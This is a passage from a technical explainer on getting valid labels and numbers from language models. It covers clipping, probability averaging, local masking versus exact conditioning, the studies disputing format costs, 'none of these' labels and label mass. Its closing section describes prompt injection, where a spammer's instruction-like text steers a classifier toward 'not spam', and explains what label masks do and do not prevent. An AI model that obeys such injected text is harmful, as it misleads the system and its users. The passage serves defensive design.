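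$$|\operatorname{clip}(p) - y| \le |p - y| \quad \text{whenever } a \le y \le b$$

where $p$ is the model's number and $y$ the right one. Clipping can therefore never make an answer worse, as long as the right answer is in the range.

Clipping can still hide a misunderstanding about the scale. If the developer wanted ratings from 1 to 5 but the model uses 0 to 100, it might answer 20 for a bad review and 80 for a good one, and clipping turns both into 5. The last row of the table shows the opposite mix-up, where the model writes 0.85 for 85%. Neither method corrects this, and the pattern also cuts the answer to 0, which removes the evidence of the mix-up. A developer who clips should count how often it happens, because a high count suggests that the model is using the wrong scale.

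Clipping needs a number, so it cannot help with an answer like "quite similar", but the two methods combine well. The software can use a loose pattern that allows any number of up to, say, six digits, and then clip the result. Every final answer is then in the range, and "150" becomes 100 instead of 15.

A fixed list of the same 101 numbers has the same problem as the pattern, since it blocks the same digits. Rounding to the values in a list also adds an error of up to half a step. On a scale from 1 to 5, steps of 1 can add up to 0.5, and T5's steps of 0.2 can add up to 0.1. Steps of 0.01 would add at most 0.005, but the list would need 401 values.

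*Averaging* avoids both rounding and cut-off digits. Instead of taking one number, the software scores every point on the scale and weights it by its probability:

$$\hat{s} = \sum_{s \in L} s \cdot q(s)$$

Here $q(s)$ is the model's probability for the point $s$, divided by the label mass so that the weights add up to 1. An average of numbers from 1 to 5 is always between 1 and 5, so the result cannot leave the range. It also uses information that a single answer throws away, as two invented reviews show:

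| Review | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most probable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.55 |

Greedy decoding gives both reviews a 4, but the average separates them.

Whether the average is more accurate depends on the measure. If the probabilities are right, the average gives the lowest expected squared error of any answer. For review B, that error falls from 0.85 to 0.65. The expected absolute error rises slightly, from 0.65 to 0.70, because the median, 4, minimizes that measure.

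Averaging also pulls scores toward the middle. A model that gives 5 a probability of 0.9 and 4 a probability of 0.1 gets an average of 4.9, and the average reaches 5 only when 5 has a probability of 1. If the model splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5, the average is 3, even though the model gives 3 almost no probability. The probabilities are also often wrong, as Cook and Song's calibration errors showed, so it is worth testing the averages on some labeled examples.

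Averaging works best on short scales. On a scale of five single-digit numbers, the software needs the probabilities of only five tokens, which are usually among the 20 that OpenAI can return at each step. On a scale from 0 to 100, the probability of a first token "1" can include 1, 10 to 19 and 100, so the software has to calculate the probability of each complete number.

All four remedies produce a number even when the input doesn't contain one. Google Cloud suggests letting a field be empty. In its example, a weekly weather forecast leaves out Tuesday's wind speed, so the model returns a temperature of 64 for that day and no wind speed. If the field had required a number, the model would have had to make one up.

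## What enforcement does to accuracy, and the errors it hides

Constrained decoding guarantees a valid answer, but it can change which valid answer comes out. In an invented example, the allowed labels are "shipping-delay" and "return-request". For one message, the model gives the first token "shipping" a probability of 0.6 and "return" 0.3. After "shipping", it gives "-delay" only 0.05 and nearly all the rest to "-issue", but "shipping-issue" is not an allowed label. After "return", it gives "-request" 0.9.

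The full label "shipping-delay" therefore has a probability of 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, and "return-request" has 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, which makes it nine times as likely. But greedy decoding with a mask, which blocks disallowed tokens, picks "shipping" first because it is the more likely of the two tokens that can start an allowed label. The mask then allows only "-delay", so the answer is "shipping-delay". Sampling with the mask gives the same answer two times in three, since 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.67.

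### Local masking and exact conditioning

This kind of masking is *local*. At each step it checks whether a token can lead to an allowed label, and ignores how likely the model is to complete that label. *Exact conditioning* uses the probabilities of the whole labels and divides each by the label mass, which is 0.30 here:

| Method | shipping-delay | return-request |
|---|---|---|
| Local mask, greedy decoding | always | never |
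| Local mask, sampling | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Exact conditioning, sampling | 0.03 / 0.30 = 0.10 | 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.90 |

Local masking also divides the whole-label probabilities, but by a different number for each label. If $Z_t$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$, then

$$P_{\text{mask}}(\ell \mid x) = \frac{P(\ell \mid x)}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

The product is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for "shipping-delay" and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for "return-request". Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger result, so the mask gives the bigger boost to "shipping-delay", the label where it blocked more.

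*The Parser Already Knows* (2026), which proposes a lightweight correction for this bias, illustrates it with strings of five binary digits. The valid strings are 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. If the model assigns every string the same probability, each valid one should have a probability of 1/17. With local masking, half of the samples start with 0 and must continue as 00000, so that string gets a probability of 1/2 and the other 16 get 1/32 each.

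Exact conditioning follows the model's probabilities, but it can still choose the wrong label. In the shipping example, the model's most probable answer was "shipping-issue". If the message is about a shipping problem, "shipping-delay" could be a better label than "return-request", and the local mask would have chosen it only by accident.

Software can also make the correction one token at a time. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the formula for the exact probability of the next token $v$ after the text $w$:

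$$p_{\text{exact}}(v \mid w) = p(v \mid w) \cdot \frac{h(wv)}{h(w)}$$

Here $h$ is the chance that the model, writing freely from that point, would produce a valid answer. In the example, $h$ is 0.30 at the start, 0.05 after "shipping" and 0.9 after "return". The formula gives 0.6 × 0.05 / 0.30 = 0.10 for "shipping" and 0.3 × 0.9 / 0.30 = 0.90 for "return", as in the table.

With a label list, there is no need to approximate $h$, because label scoring of the kind Cook and Song use gives the probability of every whole label. A retry loop at temperature 1 also samples from the exact distribution, and in this example it would take about 3.3 tries on average (1 / 0.30). JSON and program code are harder because they have too many valid outputs to score, and a retry loop can run almost forever if nearly every attempt is invalid.

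*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) approximates the exact distribution for such formats. It builds on sequential Monte Carlo, which writes many answers in parallel and adjusts how many copies of each it keeps as it goes. Suppose the method starts 900 copies of the shipping example with a local mask. About 600 begin with "shipping" and 300 with "return". At the next step, each copy gets a weight equal to $Z_t$, so the "shipping" copies weigh 600 × 0.05 = 30 in total and the "return" copies 300 × 0.9 = 270. The method then draws a new set of 900 according to these weights. About 90 say "shipping-delay" and 810 "return-request", which are the exact shares.

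With only a few copies, the result is much rougher. Dang and colleagues therefore train a hidden Markov model, a far simpler statistical model, to imitate the language model, and use it to estimate how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending. Their method also blocks tokens that would leave too few tokens to finish within the limit.

They tested the new method on 1,000 requests that required Llama 3.1 8B to call a software function in JSON. With 16 copies, accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 69.7% for sequential Monte Carlo with local masks. With four copies, 4.7% of outputs were invalid with local masks and none were with the new method. The new method took 3 to 10 times as long per token as writing without a constraint, which is a lot of extra time for two points of accuracy.

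The gain is probably even smaller in classification when the prompt lists the labels. The newer models in Cook and Song's tests almost never answered outside the label set, so $Z_t$ must usually have been close to 1. When it is, local masking and exact conditioning give nearly the same probabilities.

### The dispute over accuracy

Much of the worry about constrained decoding goes back to Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*. They compared answers in ordinary text with answers in JSON mode, which restricts the output to valid JSON. These are some of their results, in percent correct, with text first and JSON mode second:

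| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Letter (join the last letters of some names) | 56.7 → 1.8 | 65.4 → 0.7 | 70.1 → 7.6 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 76.6 → 29.9 | 89.3 → 47.8 | 74.7 → 65.4 |
| DDXPlus (49 diseases) | 44.1 → 51.9 | 41.6 → 84.9 | 12.0 → 22.6 |
| MultiFin (5 financial topics) | 63.0 → 66.0 | 63.5 → 66.8 | 60.3 → 54.8 |
| Sports (plausible or not) | 67.2 → 76.8 | 79.9 → 77.8 | 69.5 → 72.1 |
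| Task 280 (types of stereotype) | 72.7 → 78.1 | 68.6 → 67.2 | 65.3 → 74.6 |

People mostly cite this study for the losses in the first two rows. The other four tasks are classification, and JSON mode did better in 9 of their 12 comparisons. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers prevented mistakes. That can't be the whole reason, because asking Gemini for JSON without enforcing it had already raised its score on the disease task from 41.6% to 60.3%.

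At least for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the collapse on Last Letter happened because all its JSON-mode replies put the answer before the reasoning, so the model had to join the letters without first working through the names. When Tam and colleagues tried GPT-4o mini with a feature that enforces a full schema, the large losses did not appear. Its score fell from 94.6% to 91.7% on GSM8K and rose from 83.1% to 86.1% on Last Letter.

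In JSON mode, the prompt has to ask for JSON and the software then enforces it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the two effects separately. Six open models answered mathematics, science and logic problems in free text or in one of four formats. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it with a mask lowered it by another 1.6, so most of the loss came from the request.

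Three of the four commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. Enforcing the format with a mask could still sharply reduce accuracy in some cases. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics when the mask enforced XML, another text format, but only 3 points when the prompt asked for it. Under the mask, the model often wrote placeholders instead of answers. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model for enforced JSON and that this training did not carry over to XML.

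They left out one condition, masking with no mention of the format in the prompt, because it produced incoherent text. Galeone and colleagues had run constrained decoding this way when they compared it with their optimized prompts, and this setup probably explains much of why constrained decoding performed poorly there.

### Steering into improbable text

Two other papers from 2026 attribute more of the lost accuracy to the mask. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) call $Z_t$ the feasible mass and measure the distortion at each step as $\log(1/Z_t)$, which is zero if the mask removes nothing and grows as $Z_t$ shrinks. A model about to write "The answer is 14" gives an opening brace very little probability. If the mask forces the brace anyway, the model has to continue from text it would rarely have written, and the distortion adds up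 over the quotation marks, field names and colons that follow.

Their remedy is to let the model write an unconstrained draft, then produce the constrained answer with the draft in its context. The draft makes the required tokens more likely, so the mask has less to remove. On GSM8K, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's share of answers that were both correct and in the right format from 15.2% to 39.0%. Across six models and four data sets, the average rose from 32.9% to 43.5%.

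It is hard to say how much of this gain comes from lower distortion. In one of their examples, the model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 in a format with a single field for the answer. Ordinary constrained decoding gives 27, the value of the intermediate step 2x − 1. With a draft, the model gives the right answer, 14. The draft made the format more probable, but it also gave the model room to finish the calculation.

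Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, studied faulty constraints. They had six models write TypeScript programs with and without software that blocked any token leading to a type error. With Qwen2.5 32B at a low temperature, 72.3% of the constrained programs passed their tests, compared with 82.3% of the unconstrained ones. The other models showed the same pattern in nearly every setting.

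The software didn't support all of TypeScript. For example, it rejected functions that refer to something defined later in the program, which TypeScript allows. When a model was about to write such a reference, the mask forced it into an unlikely continuation, and the model sometimes kept writing until it ran out of time or tokens. In a separate experiment with rules for syntax only, a complete set of rules increased the number of correct programs by 2.5% (for a 32-billion-parameter model) to 54% (for a 2-billion-parameter model), while incomplete rules reduced it by as much as 97%.

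A label list is also incomplete if it lacks a label that some messages need. Here the model can't keep generating text, so it writes one of the other labels and stops.

### A proof that masking cannot hurt

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions a mask cannot lower the chance of a right answer. (This is a different group from the one behind the YES-and-NO method.) They hold the prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning fixed, and assume that the mask allows the right answer, $y^*$. The proof needs only the formula for local masking:

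$$P_{\text{mask}}(y^* \mid x) = \frac{P(y^* \mid x)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge P(y^* \mid x)$$

Each $Z_t$ is a sum of probabilities, so it is at most 1. Dividing the right answer's probability by the product of the $Z_t$ therefore cannot lower it. If the mask blocks any token with positive probability while the model generates that answer, the answer's probability rises.

In the shipping example, the mask raises the probability of "return-request" from 0.27 to 0.33 and that of "shipping-delay" from 0.03 to 0.67 by taking probability away from "shipping-issue" and other invalid answers. Because both rise, the theorem holds whichever label is right, even though "shipping-delay" gains much more.

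The experiments covered eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, one of which only extracted answers from another model's reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish format constraints, such as valid JSON, from validity constraints, which use knowledge about the answer. On Last Letter, every answer has exactly four letters, because the questions contain four names. The models reasoned freely and then gave their answer in JSON, with these accuracies in percent:

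| Model | No constraint | Valid JSON | Valid JSON and four letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

Llama's 17.4-point gain is the largest the paper reports for a validity constraint. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but then wrote "oya". With the constraint, it had to add a fourth letter and wrote "oyaa". Requiring valid JSON made almost no difference here, since the models already wrote it.

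The most relevant test for classification is a small one on film reviews. Nguyen and colleagues asked four Qwen models to answer "Positive" or "Negative". Restricting the models to those two words left three of the scores unchanged and raised the fourth from 94.6% to 94.8%. The restriction presumably had little effect because the models already gave valid answers without it.

### Where the proof stops

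A third condition in the same test broke the proof's main assumption. The prompt still specified "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask allowed only other words, such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Critical". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points, even though a word with the right sentiment counted as correct. A developer who renames a label in the mask but not in the prompt could see a similar loss.

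The assumption can also fail because of formatting details. If the program that reads the answers accepts JSON inside a code fence but the mask does not, the mask blocks answers that would have counted as correct, and accuracy can fall. The same can happen if the mask allows only one way of splitting a label into tokens and the model would normally use another.

Holding the reasoning fixed also matters, because a constraint applied from the first token changes what the model writes before its answer. Nguyen and colleagues reach no general conclusion about such constraints. When they forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", accuracy on mathematics problems usually rose, but one model's accuracy on a set of competition problems fell by 6.6 points.

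The theorem also compares masking only with free writing in which every invalid answer counts as wrong, so masking can satisfy the theorem and still do worse than retrying until the answer is valid. If "return-request" is the right label in the shipping example, masking raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.27 to 0.33, while retrying raises it to 0.90.

Finally, the proof covers sampling, but most of the experiments used temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding. Part of the result carries over by a different argument. Under the same assumptions, masking never turns a right greedy answer into a wrong one, because each token of the right answer already ranks first and is allowed, so the mask changes nothing.

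The promised improvement does not carry over to greedy decoding. In the example, greedy decoding produces "shipping-issue" without a mask and "shipping-delay" with one. If the right label is "return-request", the chance of producing it is zero in both cases, even though the mask removed a great deal of probability from invalid answers. A developer has to measure whether greedy masking helps on such messages.

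### Reasoning before the constrained answer

If a label mask applies from the first token, the model has to choose a label immediately, and the scores for that token come from a single pass through the network. A model that reasons first can write down intermediate results, and its label then depends on them.

In *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), GPT-4o mini solved 60% of a set of hard mathematics problems when it answered in free text. When it was forced to answer through a function call, a format with fields for software to read, it filled in the fields without reasoning first and solved only 10%. OpenAI's JSON mode, which left more room for reasoning, scored 9 points lower than free text, a difference that could be due to chance.

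Fan also tested a long JSON format, requested in the prompt but not enforced, with separate fields for the known values, the approach and each step. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's stayed at about 89%. Much of Haiku's loss came from answers that hit the token limit, which may be why Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same model with simpler formats.

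When the models solved the problem in ordinary text and then converted the result to JSON, Haiku recovered 80% of its loss and GPT-4o mini 87%. Lee and colleagues tried the same two-step method in 72 combinations of model, task and format. Accuracy was significantly higher than with a single step in 42 of them and lower in 2. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad helped in 43 combinations but hurt in 11. The two-step method needs a second call to the model and roughly twice as many tokens.

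Reasoning in a JSON field works less well than reasoning freely, even when the field comes before the answer. In Nguyen and colleagues' Last Letter test, Llama 3 8B got 2% right when it reasoned inside a constrained JSON field and 71% when it reasoned freely and only the answer was constrained. The difference was much smaller for Qwen3.5 9B, which got 88.9% and 92.8% respectively.

Reasoning can also make the mask less disruptive. Suppose the model in the shipping example first writes that the buyer wants to send the item back. It might then give "return" a probability of 0.97 and "shipping" 0.02, with "-request" at 0.99 after "return" and "-delay" at 0.50 after "shipping". Sampling with a local mask then picks "return-request" 98% of the time, and exact conditioning picks it 99% of the time, so the choice between them hardly matters.

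These tests used mathematics, science questions and puzzles, which often take several steps to solve. Choosing a simple topic label may need no intermediate steps, and generating a few hundred tokens of reasoning for a three-token label would not be worth the computation at eBay's 250 messages a second.

### Inputs that fit no label

Even exact conditioning has to return a label from the list. If a message belongs under none of them, the method divides whatever small probabilities the labels have by their sum, and the result can look confident:

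| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| P(shipping-delay) | 0.90 | 0.0090 |
| P(return-request) | 0.08 | 0.0008 |
| Label mass | 0.98 | 0.0098 |
| Share of "shipping-delay" after rescaling | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The software reports "shipping-delay" with 92% confidence for both messages. For message B, the model would have written something else 99% of the time.

The OpenAI forum user's fine-tuned model gave almost no probability to either of its two labels on one document, and the user noticed because the output was blank. With a mask, greedy decoding would have returned "simple", and the document would have looked like any other classified document.

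Stray answers can also reveal a gap in the list. Kasliwal and Singh treat eBay's invented tags as errors, which is right for software that needs one of the 112 topics. But if "shipping-issue" keeps appearing, the list may lack a general tag for shipping problems. A mask would spread those messages over the existing shipping tags, and the topic counts would not show that a tag was missing.

A developer can keep some of this information by turning off the mask for a small sample of messages. At eBay's load, a 1% sample would be 216,000 messages a day. If 0.26% of them got a stray tag, there would be about 560 examples a day to review.

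### Adding a "none of these" label

The obvious remedy is to add "none of these" to the list. The mask then allows a valid answer for messages that fit no other label, and the software can pass them to a person. The closest evidence for this comes from the film reviews in Zeng and colleagues' study, where the untuned Qwen2 model gave almost no unusable answers when the list included "neutral" and two stronger labels. With only "positive" and "negative" on the list, a mask would have changed every "neutral" answer to one of those two.

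If "none of these" is added to the list of labels but was never a right answer in training, a fine-tuned model may almost never choose it, because the loss pushed its probability down along with every other wrong answer. The model needs training examples that fit no other label, and these are hard to collect because they have little in common. A model that is only prompted can make the opposite mistake and choose "none of these" for difficult messages that do have a label. The rate of "none of these" on messages that have a label is therefore as important as the rate on those that don't.

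"None of these" can mean that the message is about something else, that it is too short to judge, or that two labels fit equally well. Whoever revises the label list needs to see the first kind, while the other two call for more information from the buyer or a decision from a person. Separate labels would keep these cases apart if the model can distinguish them.

When several labels can apply to one message, an empty answer serves the same purpose. eBay's DeBERTa tagger can answer no to all 112 topics. A generative model can return no labels only if the format allows an empty list. If the schema requires at least one tag, the mask will force the model to write one.

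### Low label mass as a warning

The two messages in the table have label masses of 0.98 and 0.0098, so a developer could send messages with a low label mass to a person. Local masking does not calculate label mass, but it calculates $Z_t$ at every step to rescale the probabilities, and saving those values takes almost no extra work. In the shipping example, $Z_t$ is 0.9 at the first step and 0.05 at the second, which means the mask removed 95% of the model's probability at the second step.

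A low value can have several causes, though. The model may have been about to write "The topic is" before a valid label, or to write a synonym of a label. It may also assign more probability to a token that starts with a space. Reddy and colleagues' low values at the opening brace seem similarly harmless, since they came from the format and did not indicate whether the question had an answer. Saving the most probable blocked tokens along with $Z_t$ would help distinguish these cases. For example, "-issue" among those tokens would suggest that a label is missing from the list, whereas "The" probably would not.

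High label mass is an even less reliable sign that a label fits. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' tests on MMLU, the answer choices received most of the probability even without a question, and adding the question hardly changed that. Most of the label mass in such a prompt therefore comes from listing the labels, and a message that fits no label may get nearly as much as one that does. Fine-tuning on the label set probably has a similar effect, because it teaches the model to write those labels after any input.

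So there is no reason to expect one threshold, such as 0.5, to work everywhere. A developer would have to collect some messages that fit no label and check how far their label mass overlaps with that of ordinary messages under the same prompt. Even a good threshold can produce many false alarms. If 1% of 10,000 messages fit no label, and the warning catches 80% of those but also flags 2% of the rest, it flags 80 messages correctly and 198 by mistake. The warning may still be worthwhile, because a person would have to read only 278 messages to find 80 of the 100 that fit no label.

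If a commercial interface returns only the final label, the developer cannot see how much total probability the model gave the allowed labels. In practice, the developer can instead add a "none of these" label or let the model answer freely on a sample of inputs.

### When new labels are welcome

In some tasks, the model is meant to give answers outside the known list. *Open Vocabulary Extreme Classification Using Generative Models*, from Meta, deals with catalogs that hold thousands of tags but are never complete, such as the product categories of an online shop. Its method, GROOV, fine-tunes T5 to write a series of tags for each text and does not mask the output. People can then review the new tags and add the useful ones to the catalog.

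The developers changed the training loss to suit this. A product can have several right tags, and their order doesn't matter. But the ordinary loss compares the output with one particular order, so if the next tag in that order is B, it penalizes the model for starting on A or C, even if all three are right. GROOV's loss adds up the probabilities of every token that could start or continue a right tag not yet written:

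$$\sigma_G = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} e^{z_i}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{z_i}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $N$ is the size of the vocabulary and $G$ is the set of acceptable next tokens. The sum over $G$ is like $Z_t$, but it covers the tokens of the right tags, and training increases it. A mask covers the tokens of all the allowed labels and does not change the model.

To test whether the model could find missing tags, the developers took a large set of Amazon products, chose 1,000 categories and moved every training example that had at least one of them to the test set. Because categories often occur together, this also removed some others from training, leaving 1,870 categories in the test set that the model had never seen as answers. The developers counted how many of these the model wrote at least once, since one good suggestion is enough for a reviewer to add the category.

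The remaining suggestions are harder to judge. The people who labeled the data could not consider thousands of tags for every product, so a tag that counts as wrong may be one they overlooked. The model may also write a synonym of the official name, which an exact comparison rejects. The developers therefore also had people review the generated tags.

A company can use both approaches together. The constrained model labels every message, so the software always gets a topic it can handle, while an unconstrained model generates possible new topics from a sample of messages. Before a new topic is added to the list, someone checks that it isn't another name for an existing one.

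### Hostile input

Some people benefit from a wrong label. A seller might want a forbidden product to pass as an ordinary one, and a spammer wants the label "not spam". They can influence the answer through the text they write, because it is part of the model's input and the whole input affects the model's scores. Writing text that looks like instructions to the model is known as *prompt injection*.

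A fixed label set prevents the model from writing a web address, a command or part of its confidential instructions in the label field, whatever the message contains. With 112 labels, a single answer carries at most $\log_2 112 \approx 6.8$ bits of information, about as much as one typed character. This protection holds only if the list comes from the developer. If the software builds the list from the message, the sender can help decide what the model can write.

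The mask does not prevent a wrong choice among the allowed labels. It leaves the order of the allowed tokens unchanged at each step, so if a spam message makes "not spam" the most probable label, the model can still output that label. In a filter with two labels, that error is enough to get the message delivered. A classification head has the same limitation, although a small classifier that was never trained to follow instructions may react less to text that looks like an instruction.

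Enforcement can make it harder to notice when a model has followed instructions in a message. Without a mask, the model may write something odd that the parser will reject, whereas a masked model always returns an ordinary label. Free reasoning before the label also needs protection, because the mask does not cover it. If other software acts on that text or shows it to users, the message can affect more than the choice of label.

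How much a wrong label matters depends on what the system does with it. If the label only sends a message to the wrong queue, someone will probably notice and move the message. If the label approves a refund or removes a safety check, the decision should also depend on something the sender cannot write, such as the order record or a person's approval.
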